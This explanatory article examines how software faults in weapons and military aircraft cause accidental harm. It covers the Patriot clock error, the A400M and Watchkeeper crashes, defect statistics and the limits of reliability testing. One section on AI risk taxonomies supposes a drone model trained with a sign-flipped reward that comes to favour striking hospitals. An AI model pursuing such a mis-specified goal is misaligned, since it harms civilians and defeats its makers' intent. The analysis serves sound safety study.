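# Accidental harm from complex military software

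## What counts as accidental harm from military software?

Military control software operates weapons, warning systems and military vehicles. On a warship, it turns radar echoes into a list of moving objects, tracks each one, estimates whether it is an airliner or a missile, aims the launchers and, if the crew allows it, fires. Software on fighter aircraft, air defence batteries and drones does much of the same work and often steers the vehicle as well. When this software goes wrong, it can kill people nobody meant to harm, including the weapon's own crew, friendly troops and passing civilians.

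These programs are very large. Aegis, the combat system on the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, detects, tracks and destroys threats in the air, on the sea and underwater. *Aegis Modernization Program*, by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, lists the system's parts, which include several radars, a five-inch gun, the close-in gun Phalanx and launch cells for half a dozen types of missile. Lockheed Martin, which builds Aegis, put the software at 14 million lines of code in 2021, enough to fill 280,000 pages at fifty lines a page. The company keeps the code in one common library for the whole fleet.

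Published counts of the lines of code in the F-35 fighter's software vary. Stephen Silver's *‘Predominantly Unusable’* quotes a Bloomberg figure from March 2026 of more than 20 million. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported an older estimate of 24 million from an official of the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor. BAE Systems' *Software engineers play leading role in F-35 development* (2016) gives a figure of more than eight million. The counts probably cover different software, since the programs aboard the jet are only part of the software that keeps it flying. By any of these counts, the software is too long to be free of mistakes. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security, calls some errors inevitable in systems with millions of lines of code.

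### From mistake to accident

Several steps separate a programmer's mistake from a death, and the sequence usually stops at one of them. The mistake leaves a defect (a bug) in the program, which is there even if it has not yet had any effect. Under some particular condition, the defect causes a failure, meaning that the system does something other than what its users intended. If the failure hurts someone, it is an accident.

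*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), draws the same line. It counts only failures that end in unintended harm to people as accidents, and notes that a failing weapon may keep working in a very altered way. Because weapons are supposed to hurt people, the paper treats a weapon accident as harm to people whom nobody intended to harm, or harm at a time or place that nobody intended.

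A defect in military software rarely leads to a failure and then to harm, as an invented ship-defence program illustrates. Its specification, the written statement of what the software is supposed to do, requires it to follow 500 objects at once. A programmer sets up a table with 256 places, meaning to enlarge it later, and forgets. This defect has no effect on most days, when the radar sees forty or fifty aircraft. Suppose that 100 ships run the program for ten years and only five of them ever detect more than 256 objects at once. On those five, the program writes the new object's data over an earlier object's record, causing a failure in which the screen shows one aircraft with another's height and speed for a few seconds. On four of the ships, nobody is watching the affected aircraft, and the next radar sweep corrects the record. On the fifth, the error makes an airliner look like a diving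 missile, but the country is at peace and the crew has locked the weapons. After ten years, all 100 ships still have the defect, and it has not hurt anyone.

Ten quiet years are weak evidence, though, about an eleventh in which a war starts. In a large raid, many ships could each face a 257th object on the same day, with their weapons ready to fire.

Software failures have come close to causing harm in real aircraft. Scharre recounts that when eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down and the Air Force nearly lost the planes. Testing had not revealed the problem, even though the date line's location was well known.

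Smaller failures are routine, and nobody has a good count of them. DOT&E reports in *F-35 Lightning II*, its review of fiscal year 2025, that instability in the jet's mission systems may force a pilot to reset them in flight, which could have severe consequences in combat. The maintenance database cannot log these resets automatically, and pilots have tended to underreport them. That year, testers filed 17 deficiency reports on the capabilities of one new software version, six of them in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, so the update had evidently broken them.

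### Five origins of failure

Software can fail its users even when all its code is correct. The table separates five origins of failure, using the invented ship as the example.

| Origin | Where the fault lies | On the invented ship |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong code | The program departs from a sound specification | The specification requires 500 places and the programmer provides 256 |
| Wrong specification | The program matches its specification, but the specification is unsuitable | The specification sets 256 places because its writers never imagined a larger raid |
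| Wrong settings or data | Program and specification are sound, but someone enters a false value | A technician loads last month's identification codes for friendly aircraft |
| Misleading display | The computer holds the right information, but the screen gives the crew a wrong idea of it | A guess and a confirmed identification appear as the same symbol |
| Learned model on unfamiliar input | A program that learned from examples meets something unlike them | A model trained on clear days takes a flock of birds in fog for a missile |

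A program's table may have only 256 places because the code is wrong or because the specification is wrong, and the two errors call for different remedies. If the specification requires 500 places, engineers will find the error when they check the program against it. If the specification itself sets 256, the program will pass that check, and only someone who asks what a real raid looks like will find the problem.

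Scharre describes a civilian crash that shows how much a display can matter. In June 2009 the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 froze over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control back to the pilots. The aircraft was flying normally, but the pilots misread its signals, stalled it and crashed into the ocean, killing all 228 people on board. Scharre attributes part of their confusion to poor interfaces and to automation whose workings they could not see. The pilots' own errors also contributed, and failures of this kind typically involve both a poor display and human error.

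Learned models differ from other software because nobody writes down the rule they follow. In machine learning, engineers adjust a statistical model on large numbers of examples until its answers are useful. The resulting rule is a set of internal numbers that even the model's makers cannot easily interpret. Scharre cites an experiment on image-recognition networks that identified ordinary objects about as well as people do. The same networks classified certain patterns, which looked to people like static or wavy lines, as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Such errors can occur even when the programming is flawless, and operators have trouble foreseeing them because a person would not make them.

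In the strict sense, "coding error" means only wrong code. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, lists "software coding errors" as a cause of failure separate from human error, breakdowns in the interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, jamming and unexpected situations on the battlefield. The other causes still fall within this subject when they combine with a coding error, as they often do in practice. On the invented ship, the overwritten record becomes far more dangerous if the display doesn't show that the data changed a second ago, or if a sailor has learned to accept whatever the screen shows. UNIDIR calls that habit automation bias and lists it among the causes of failure.

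### The weapon and the person

The consequences of a software failure depend heavily on whether a person must approve an attack before the weapon fires. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human approval. People set the criteria in advance, but they don't choose the particular target. Scharre compares two anti-radar weapons. The HARM missile is only semi-autonomous because it homes in on a radar that a person has chosen, whereas the Harpy searches a wide area and attacks radars it finds on its own.

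This definition follows the Pentagon's 2012 wording. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the 2023 revision dropped the word "human" before "operator" but then defined an operator as a person, so little changed. There is little agreement beyond this, and *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, July 2026) still described a dispute over what the term means. One difficulty, which UNIDIR raised a decade earlier, is software that doesn't fire weapons but makes many of the targeting choices, by recommending targets or planning strikes before launch. A definition that covers only what happens after activation may exclude this software, even though a defect in it can send a working missile to the wrong house.

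In Scharre's terms, a weapon with a human in the loop stops and waits for approval before each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon carries on unless the person watching steps in, which they can do while an attack is under way. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene until the weapon has finished. These arrangements change the time between a software failure and its correction, but none prevents the failure. That time affects the weapon's damage potential, which is the harm it can do before someone stops it or it runs out of means. A human on the loop has no real control if events move faster than they can react, a problem Scharre compares to grabbing the wheel of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic.

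The Pentagon defines an unintended engagement as a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to attack. The 2012 wording, which Scharre quotes, also includes unacceptable collateral damage around a legitimate target. The current directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is meant to make failures that could lead to such engagements rarer and less harmful. Only some unintended engagements are software accidents, since a tired officer can order an attack on the wrong ship while every program works as it should. Software can also kill without an engagement, by shutting down a fighter's computers over the ocean or by keeping a defensive gun from firing at an incoming missile.

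### Bugs among the risks of AI

Much military software contains no artificial intelligence in the current sense, and the 256-place table could have been written in 1975. As weapons start to use learned models, their accidents also fall under research on how AI systems cause harm, which has its own ways of classifying causes.

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorted the ways an AI system can become dangerous into eight categories, based on whether it becomes dangerous before or after deployment and whether the cause is deliberate action, a mistake, the system's surroundings or its own self-modification. The "by mistake" categories include simple bugs in the source code, badly chosen goals and misunderstood commands. Yampolskiy did not consider these the chief worry, and argued that AI deliberately made malevolent is the most dangerous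 kind and the hardest to defend against.

A decade later, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Google DeepMind distinguished four kinds of risk in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, based on who, if anyone, intends or knows about the harm. In misuse, a user deliberately directs a system to do harm against its developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing that it will, as when an AI agent running a power grid is unaware that a line needs maintenance and burns it out by overloading it. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing any single one would not have prevented the harm. The researchers think severe harm from mistakes is much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, but they name military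 applications as one of two settings where it is most plausible.

Hand-written weapon software fits most naturally under mistakes, since a table with 256 places can't know that it will cause harm. An attack differs from a bug in that somebody wants the harm, but attackers often exploit bugs. An enemy who learned of the table's limit could send up enough cheap decoys to fill it. This would deliberately create a rare condition that otherwise has to arise by chance, and trigger a defect that had been harmless for ten years.

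Distinguishing a bug from a system that pursues the wrong goal is harder. Shah and colleagues give a broad definition of what it means for an AI system to "know" something. The reason for the harm must lie in the system or its training rather than in the circumstances around it. An error in the reward function, the formula that scores a model's behaviour during training, therefore counts as misalignment even if the model could never describe the error.

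Engineers might train a model to guide a radar-hunting drone, using a formula meant to give one point for each radar the model hits and subtract ten for each hospital. If a programmer leaves out the minus sign, hitting a hospital earns ten points instead. The model may still look sound in tests if the training simulations contain few hospitals. Under Yampolskiy's scheme, this harm is "by mistake" because a typing error caused it. (He gives a similar flipped sign as an example of harm on purpose, but in that case a hacker flips it.) For Shah and colleagues, it is misalignment, because the fault entered through training and the model now pursues a goal its makers never wanted. Both labels are accurate, since the first describes the cause and the second describes the result.

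The difference affects how engineers repair each system. They can fix the ship's program by enlarging the table. To fix the drone, they have to restore the minus sign and then train the model again, because it has already learned from the faulty formula.

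## How does an error in code lead to deaths?

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Los Angeles Times, in *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, put the number of wounded at 97, while Saǧlam, in *Deadly Round-Off Error*, gives 98. A Patriot battery, made up of a radar, a control station and eight missile launchers, was protecting the air base at Dhahran and should have engaged the Scud. It never fired. The Iraqis intended the harm, but a software defect had disabled the defence against it. (In 2003 Patriots failed in the opposite way and shot down friendly aircraft.)

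The official account is GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). GAO, then the General Accounting Office, investigated at the request of a congressional subcommittee chairman, and its staff checked the Army's explanation against the program's machine instructions.

### A third of a second

After a Patriot radar detects an object, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the detection to predict where it will appear next. The computer then processes only the echoes from a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the system treats it as a confirmed Scud and keeps tracking it. If the computer puts the gate in the wrong place, it discards the Scud's echo.

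The prediction depended on the clock, which counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To get seconds, the program multiplied the count by one tenth. In binary, one tenth is an endless fraction (0.000110011001100…), as one third is in decimal. The Patriot's computer, a 1970s design, held numbers during a calculation in registers of only 24 bits, so the program cut the fraction off after 23 binary places. This made each tick of the clock come out about 0.000000095 seconds short.

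The clock ticks 3.6 million times in 100 hours. At 0.0000000954 seconds per tick, the error grows to about 0.343 seconds, so the program calculated roughly 359,999.657 seconds instead of 360,000. GAO worked out how far the range gate would move after various running times. The last column below shows the same calculation with the Scud speed GAO gives elsewhere, 3,750 miles per hour or 1,676 metres per second.

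| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate according to GAO (metres) | Shift at 1,676 m/s (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 414 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 |

GAO's well-known figure of 687 metres is larger than the missile speed GAO gives multiplied by the clock error it gives. Dividing GAO's shifts by its clock errors gives about 2,000 metres per second, so whoever calculated the shifts must have assumed a faster missile. GAO doesn't explain the difference.

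The outcome is the same whichever speed is used. Officials at the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, told GAO that the system loses a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50 percent or more, which would happen after about 20 hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so after 100 hours it was about five times that limit.

### Why the errors did not cancel

Robert Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (July 1992) that a slow clock shouldn't have mattered much, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses rather than the absolute time. If both times are short by the same amount, the error disappears when the program subtracts one from the other.

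Suppose a battery has been on for exactly 100 hours when it detects a Scud, and it detects the missile again one second later. The old conversion turns these times into 359,999.6567 and 360,000.6567 seconds. The difference is one second, to within a millionth of a second, and a Scud moves less than two millimetres in that millionth. If both times were converted this way, the battery could have run for weeks without losing its target.

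According to Skeel, the problem came from an incomplete improvement to the Patriot's software. The software was about 20 years old and written in assembly language, which spells out the processor's instructions one at a time. When the Army sent Patriots to the Gulf, programmers modified the software to handle fast ballistic missiles. One change was a new routine that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed this conversion in about half a dozen places, but the programmers didn't insert the new routine in all of them.

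From then on, the program could subtract an old-style time from a new-style one. In the example, it would subtract 359,999.6567 from 360,001 and get 1.3433 seconds instead of one. The Scud flies more than half a kilometre in that extra third of a second, so the program would set the range gate that much too far along its path.

Skeel doesn't name the people who supplied these details. The explanation is still persuasive because it shows why an error in absolute time should upset a calculation that uses only differences, which GAO leaves open. It also means that the program would have kept the gate over the Scud if it had used either the old conversion or the new one throughout. The failure occurred only when the program mixed the two and the battery had been running for a long time.

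The Patriot's designers didn't plan for it to run for long periods. They expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to move every few hours so the enemy couldn't find it. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, it stayed in fixed positions and faced missiles travelling at about five times the speed of sound.

### Two weeks' warning

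The Army had evidence of the problem before the attack. Patriots had no built-in performance recorder, and US commanders chose not to attach portable ones because they feared causing an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of continuous running.

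These figures are enough to calculate the safe running time. A shift of 20 percent in eight hours is 2.5 percent an hour, which reaches 50 percent at 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials did not use the Israeli data to calculate such a limit. They considered the Israeli experience unusual and assumed that other users weren't running their systems for eight hours or more at a time.

Officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February the project office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, and said a software change was coming. The message did not specify how many hours were too long. Officials told GAO they had seen no need for more detail, because they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose a target.

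The battery at Dhahran had been on for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived on 25 February. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. The Army blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime.

Crews could have removed the error without new software by restarting the computer every few hours. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, but the Dhahran crew had no figure for how often to do it.

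The defect removed whatever chance the battery had of intercepting the Scud, but it is less certain that a restart would have saved the 28 soldiers. Skeel mentions serious doubts about the Patriot's ability to hit Scuds at all, so a battery with a perfect clock might have fired and missed.

### Missing engine data at Seville

Correct code can also fail if it lacks the data it needs. In May 2015 an Airbus A400M, a four-engined military transport, crashed near Seville on a test flight, killing four of the six crew. The Spanish military investigators' report is confidential. Much of what is public about it comes from *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* (2017) by the Reuters journalist Tim Hepher, who saw extracts and spoke to three people familiar with the inquiry.

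Before the flight, Airbus workers installed engine software on the aircraft. The first attempt failed and wiped data for three of the four engines, and the next upload did not restore it. AirLive's *Airbus transport #A400M crash caused by “wipe” of critical engine control data* (2015), a blog post that credits Reuters, identifies the lost data as torque calibration parameters. Torque is the turning force in an engine's shaft, and the control computer presumably needed these parameters to convert a sensor reading into engine power. The pilots had no warning of the missing data until the engines failed in flight.

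Airbus' *Statement regarding Accident Information Transmission (AIT) to A400M operators*, issued that June, confirmed that the power of engines 1, 2 and 3 froze after lift-off and that they did not respond normally to the crew. Hepher's three sources add that the power froze at maximum, which made the aircraft climb and accelerate. Air traffic controllers had told the crew to stay at 1,500 feet, so the pilots tried to reduce power. According to the news report *Airbus says crashed A400M had triple engine failure*, they could do so only by moving the levers to idle, and the power froze again when they tried to increase it. With one working engine left, the aircraft crashed in a field seconds later.

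Holding an engine at its last power setting may be sensible when only one engine loses its data, since the pilots can fly on the other three. Here one faulty installation affected three engines at once, so the spare engines that normally protect a large aircraft were little help. Some experts told Reuters that the crew could have ignored the controllers and climbed to a safer height before adjusting the power. But investigators found that nobody had trained the pilots for this situation and the aircraft's troubleshooting system didn't help them.

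As at Dhahran, there had been a warning. In October 2014 the engine-makers' consortium, Europrop International, told Airbus and the European Aviation Safety Agency that installation errors could erase engine data, possibly without alerting technicians before take-off. The consortium had human error in mind, whereas the investigators attributed the actual data loss to a technical fault. They still judged the response insufficient and thought the warning should have led to a fuller analysis of the installation process.

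Airbus and the engine-makers' consortium still dispute who is responsible for the software. Airbus maintains that the consortium's design did not meet Airbus's specifications, which the consortium denies. They also disagree about whose staff should have installed the software. Without the full report, outsiders can't tell whether the program lacked a check that its specification required or the specification left the check out.

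### A drone that registered a landing in the clouds

A British Army Watchkeeper drone crashed at Boscombe Down in November 2015. Nobody was hurt, but the cause is unusually well documented. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) reproduces parts of the landing software's specification and a log of the drone's last minute.

Watchkeeper is a surveillance drone with an 11-metre wingspan and a weight of up to half a tonne. Its operators command it to land, and an onboard computer steers it by moving the control surfaces. The computer has to recognise touchdown because it then pushes the nose down to give the steerable nosewheel grip. An older drone, the Hermes 450, detected touchdown with a mechanical switch on the main landing gear. Some of these switches had failed, and Thales, Watchkeeper's main contractor, thought rough airstrips would make damage more likely,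 so it replaced the switch with a calculation.

The calculation has three stages:

- Two laser altimeters under the fuselage measure the distance to the ground. When they read less than one metre for a tenth of a second, the computer opens a short period in which it can register a touchdown.
- The computer subtracts the rate at which the nose is rising or falling from a measure of vertical acceleration. If the result exceeds 7, it registers a touch. The designers chose this test because a landing jolts the aircraft upwards just as the nose drops.
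- A large enough vertical acceleration after the touch counts as a bounce. A further, quite small, change in acceleration then counts as final contact with the ground.

On the day of the crash, the cloud base was less than 100 feet above the runway. The computer began using the laser altimeters at the start of the landing approach, about 110 metres up, although their manufacturer put their effective range at no more than 50 metres. The beams reflected off cloud just beneath the drone, so the altimeters gave readings of less than a metre. On the last two of its three approaches, the drone then tipped its nose down sharply to reach the correct glide path, and the computer registered that movement as a touchdown.

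Other safeguards should have ended each attempt. One aborts a landing when the drone seems too close to the ground too early, but the crew had switched it off because the low-cloud procedure required it. Another aborts the landing if the drone doesn't start rolling along the runway within 2.8 seconds of the first low reading. That time limit ended the first two attempts, and the crew saw a caution about a timeout. They wanted to make sure the drone would land, so after talking to the officer who had authorised the flight, they selected the master override, which cancels every automatic abort.

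The log shows what happened on the third approach.

| Seconds before impact | Height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 62.0 | 362 feet | The altimeters read 0.34 and 0.94 metres, and the touchdown period opens |
| 60.8 | | The computer registers a touch, then a bounce |
| 59.2 | | The time limit expires, but the override prevents an abort |
| 58.5 | 325 feet | The computer sets the drone's status to "on ground" |
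| 22.5 | 136 feet | The computer rejects both altimeters because their readings are inconsistent |
| 1.7 | 23 feet | The drone reaches the point for levelling out, and the computer skips to its post-landing actions |
| 0 | 0 | The drone hits the runway, nose down at 35 degrees |

The drone followed its glide path normally for nearly a minute despite the false "on ground" status. The computer rejected the faulty altimeter readings 22 seconds before the crash, but it kept the status derived from them. Aborting the landing would have reset the status, but the crew's override had prevented the computer from aborting automatically.

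The altimeters worked, and the program met its specification. The inquiry panel named "flawed VMSC software logic" as a cause of the crash (the VMSC is the onboard computer). In the terms of the ship-defence example, the specification was wrong. The computer also had height readings from GPS and from air pressure, either of which would have shown that the ground was more than 100 metres below, but the specification did not require it to compare them with the lasers at the start of the approach.

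Another Watchkeeper had already crashed in October 2014 at West Wales Airport, during Thales test flights. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) describes how that crew also engaged the master override, hoping to land before a storm. In that accident, too, the computer registered a false touchdown. The article also quotes Air Marshal Dick Garwood, head of the Defence Safety Authority, on Thales's failure to tell the Army's operators at Boscombe Down that it had restricted its own landings in cloud at West Wales since 2013.

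### Where the faults come from

Three accidents are too few to show which kinds of fault are most common. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), the computer scientist Robyn Lutz examined 387 software errors that engineers found while testing two NASA spacecraft, 134 on Voyager and 253 on Galileo. The errors that could have endangered a spacecraft arose most often because the written requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed to work, or because developers misunderstood how the software fitted together with the rest of the system.

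Lutz's sample consists of errors found late in development, when engineers were assembling the software and testing it as a whole. Programmers had presumably fixed many simple mistakes by then, so the study can't show how common coding errors are overall. This matters less for accidents, because only errors that survive until late testing could reach service.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that nearly all serious accidents involving software trace back to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. Her judgement is based on accident investigations, not a statistical sample. Watchkeeper fits it well, but Dhahran fits only in part. The designers' failure to plan for a battery that ran for days was a flaw in the requirements, but the missing calls to the new conversion routine were an ordinary programming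 mistake.

Dinghua Wang and colleagues studied software closer to that of military drones in *An Exploratory Study of Autopilot Software Bugs in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021). They analysed 569 bugs in PX4 and ArduPilot, two open-source autopilots, and identified eight types specific to drones, including mathematical errors, wrong parameters, faulty initialisation and poor support for particular hardware. Many of these are mistakes in the code itself, but the study counts bugs that developers reported, whether or not they brought down a drone, while Leveson's claim concerns accidents. The study's findings and Leveson's claim can both be true if coding errors are common and developers catch most of them before they do serious harm.

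Lutz returned to the question with Ines Carmen Mikulski in 2004, using failures that occurred after launch. They classified nearly 200 safety-critical anomalies on seven spacecraft and found that rare events and ageing hardware contributed to them. The anomalies often exposed unwritten requirements that were essential to safe operation. Watchkeeper's specification lacked such a requirement, and the inquiry panel recommended adding one to prevent the software from registering a landing while the aircraft is in the air.

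## Can testing show that a weapon's software is safe?

Testing removes many defects from a weapon's software, but some always remain. Scharre cites estimates from Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete* (2004). The software industry averages 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and rigorous testing has in some cases cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5. At those lower rates, a program of 20 million lines, about the size of the F-35's software, would still contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors.

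Even that may be optimistic. A presentation by the safety consultancy Adelard quotes McDermid and Kelly (2006), who described a consensus in parts of the field that about one fault per 1,000 lines is world class and fewer than 0.1 is exceptional. At one per 1,000, the same program would have 20,000 faults. Scharre mentions one exception, the space shuttle, whose engineers reduced the number of errors to zero, though that can only mean zero known errors, since undiscovered ones can't be counted. But the shuttle's software had only about 500,000 lines, and Scharre considers the same labour unfeasible for programs many times longer.

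For the same reason, all these totals are rough. Published error rates include only the errors that people have found, and any figure for the rest is a guess. Organisations also differ in what they count as a line of code and whether they count a misspelt comment as an error.

Most of the remaining defects hardly ever have an effect. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Testers and single crews have almost no chance of encountering any particular fault of this kind, but a large fleet can encounter such faults often. If a program has 10,000 defects and a third of them are this rare, one copy running day and night would hit one of them about every 18 months, and 1,000 copies would together hit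 nearly two a day. Most of these errors would be harmless, as the overwritten record usually is on the invented ship.

A count of defects is therefore a poor guide to how often software will fail, or how badly. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a technical standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from a program's structure or from the rate at which developers find defects. The standard's stated reason is that the available methods gave no results "in which confidence can be placed".

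### What analysts found in the Hercules

Some of the best public data on military code come from the C-130J Hercules, a transport aircraft that Lockheed developed in the 1990s. According to Granville and Harrison (1998), Britain's defence ministry ordered an outside assessment because the aircraft had many safety-critical software systems. The assessors used static analysis, examining programs without running them. Andy German of the British defence company QinetiQ published anomaly rates in the US military software journal CrossTalk (2003) for systems ranging from engine control to anti-skid brakes.

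| Programming language | Anomalies per 1,000 lines, worst program | Average | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 |
| SPARK, a restricted form of Ada that tools can check more thoroughly | | 4 | |

About 1 percent of the anomalies had safety implications. The C-130J's mission computers and their backups ran about 200,000 lines of code, according to *SPARK*, a brochure from Praxis Critical Systems, which sold the SPARK tools. At four anomalies per 1,000 lines, that makes about 800 anomalies. If the 1 percent share also held for this program, about eight of them would have had safety implications.

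German's article does not name the aircraft. Dewi Daniels, who worked on the analysis, identified it in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats* (2014), and warned readers to interpret the numbers carefully. The analysts used about seven categories of anomaly, from defects that affected flight safety to spelling mistakes in the documentation. Daniels analysed the program with 500 anomalies per 1,000 lines. Its code did not match its design, and the design did not match the requirements. Daniels understands that Lockheed cancelled the supplier's contract.

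The civil aviation software standard, DO-178B, requires more exhaustive tests for Level A, its most critical category, than for Level B. German also concluded that the extra tests achieved little, because the analysts found no discernible difference in anomaly rates between the two levels. Daniels rejected this inference in a later post, *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019). Because of time pressure, the analysts had examined most of the code before it had been fully tested, so the data could not show what testing would have caught.

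Praxis, which had a product to sell, says instead that static analysis found significant safety-critical errors in code that already had Level A certification. Both accounts may be partly true, since Daniels worked for one of the two firms that shared the analysis and Praxis describes the other firm's results. Daniels also allows that some of the software may have completed the full process. The figures are better evidence of how much suppliers differ than of how many defects remain after testing.

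### Three million hours

Engineers can also run the software for a long time and measure how often it fails, rather than count its defects. But dangerous failures in a weapon should be so rare that a test of any practical length will probably produce none, and a test without failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Suppose that a drone's software fails dangerously at a constant average rate of *r* times an hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without such a failure is e^(−*rT*). Testers who have seen no failures usually want 95 percent confidence before they claim that the rate is below *r*. This means that software with a rate of *r* would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. Setting e^(−*rT*) equal to 0.05 gives *rT* = ln 20, or about 3, so the test must last about 3/*r* hours.

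Testing for a rate of one dangerous failure per million hours would take 3 million hours of flight, or 342 years for one drone. A thousand drones would each have to fly 3,000 hours, which is 125 days without landing. Even this target is not very strict, because if those 1,000 drones later flew 1,000 hours a year each, they would still average one dangerous failure a year between them.

A single failure during the test raises the required testing to about 4.7 million hours. If engineers then fix the defect, the earlier hours no longer count in full, because the fix may have introduced a new defect. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. They say the only way to become confident in a fix is to run the software for a long time again. Weapon software changes often, and the F-35's testers found that an update can break functions that used to work.

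Civil aviation's target for its most critical systems is much stricter, at less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini defend this target as reasonable because it still implies about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They note that military requirements are often lower because protection from the enemy depends on sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple designs that help protect against a system's own faults.

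*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examined whether any statistical method could show that software meets such targets. They calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see one failure in a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. The wait would be 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

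Butler and Finelli then considered a shortcut called a reliability growth model. As engineers fix bugs, the failure rate falls, and a curve fitted to the early results might predict when it will be low enough. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. Extending that trend, they estimated that engineers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs. But by then the remaining bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the experiment's six programs, this estimate ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

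Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that if one version fails, the others can outvote it. If the versions fail independently, the calculated reliability is extremely high. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can confirm this independence at such low failure rates without the same impossible amount of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar conclusion by asking how confident an observer should be in a program after testing it. For someone who starts with no knowledge of the program, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours after *T* hours without failure is *T*/(*T* + *t*). A program that has passed a 1,000-hour test therefore has a 99 percent chance of completing a ten-hour mission, but only a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10 percent chance of lasting another 9,000.

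Starting with more knowledge, such as the developer's track record, doesn't help much. If a company's last ten products all met their reliability target, the same kind of calculation gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one won't, which is far too high for software that must almost never fail.

These arguments do not set one limit for every system. Littlewood and Strigini later complained, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that readers had attributed a fixed numerical limit to them, an idea they called absurd. By then, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the doubt was now whether the simulation was accurate and whether the program checking the results could recognise a wrong answer. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), written at the British defence ministry's laboratory, concluded that engineers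 can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in all.

### When tests differ from use

The 3/*r* rule assumes that the test resembles real use, with the same mix of weather, targets, operators and running times. Littlewood and Strigini write that there is no method for predicting software's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

The Patriot failure at Dhahran shows why test conditions need to match actual use. The system's range gate drifted too far only after about 20 hours of continuous running. If the Army had tested 1,000 batteries for 3,000 hours each but switched them off every evening, it would have collected 3 million hours of data without seeing the failure. The statistics would have been correct only for batteries that run for a day at a time, so they could not have shown whether a battery was safe to run for 100 hours.

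An engineer can load a bridge with twice the expected weight and reasonably infer that it will hold lighter loads. Software tests don't allow the same inference, because a tiny change in an input can make the program run a completely different set of instructions. The invented ship's program handles 256 objects perfectly, but testing it with 256 doesn't show what will happen when a 257th appears.

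War makes the assumption especially hard to meet. Peacetime exercises can't fully reproduce jamming, damaged equipment or exhausted crews, and the enemy has good reason to do something the testers didn't try.

### The dispute over Star Wars

This problem became a public controversy in the 1980s. In March 1983, President Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), aimed to destroy Soviet missiles in flight with weapons in space and on the ground. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft, joined a panel on the system's computing. He resigned in June 1985, which Mohr (1985) reported in The New York Times under the headline *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*.

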